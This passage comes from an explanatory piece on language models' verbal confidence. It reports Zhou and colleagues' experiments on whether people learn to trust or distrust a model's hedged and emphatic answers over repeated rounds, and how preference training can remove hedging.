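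Ordinary preference training could therefore remove hedges that a model has learned, which is another reason to teach it to express confidence last. Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to recognise their bias against hedging and adding more examples of hedging to the preference data. They also consider swapping the labels on some pairs but warn that this could introduce new biases.

### Whether readers can learn the signal

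A defender of hedging can answer that people adapt. They learn that one friend exaggerates and another is modest, and they could learn what "I think" means when a particular model uses it. Their response to a hedge after long use of the model would then matter more than their first response.

Zhou and colleagues tested this over 50 rounds with three groups of 25 new people. After each decision, participants learned whether it had been a good one. Relying on Marvin's answer earned a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, while looking up the answer earned nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on them would earn no points overall.

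In the first group, Marvin was emphatic about every right answer and hedged every wrong one. After about 20 rounds, people relied on 99% of the emphatic answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Across all rounds, they made the right choice 97% of the time.

In the second group, Marvin was emphatically wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, and then his wording always matched his accuracy. People chose well 76% of the time in those first rounds, and this rose to only 86% in the remaining 30. They had also begun to trust more of his hedged answers, although every one of those was wrong. In the third group, Marvin instead hedged unnecessarily five times, and people recovered completely, choosing well 98% of the time in the later rounds. People therefore seem to forgive a model much sooner for being underconfident than for being overconfident. Zhou and colleagues note that this agrees with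 a 2023 study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, which used numerical confidence.

So people can quickly learn a reliable signal, but the first group's signal was perfect. The signal in the second group's first 20 rounds was closer to the signal from real models. If half of those answers were wrong, as in the game as a whole, Marvin's wording had an AUROC of 0.75. The damage from those rounds lasted for at least the next 30. The researchers also left out the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, which probably makes people look like faster learners than they are.

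Fifty rounds are also few compared with months of using an assistant, during which a developer may replace the model. The larger difference is that Marvin's players learned the correct answer after every question, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday and doesn't check the answer may never find out it was wrong.
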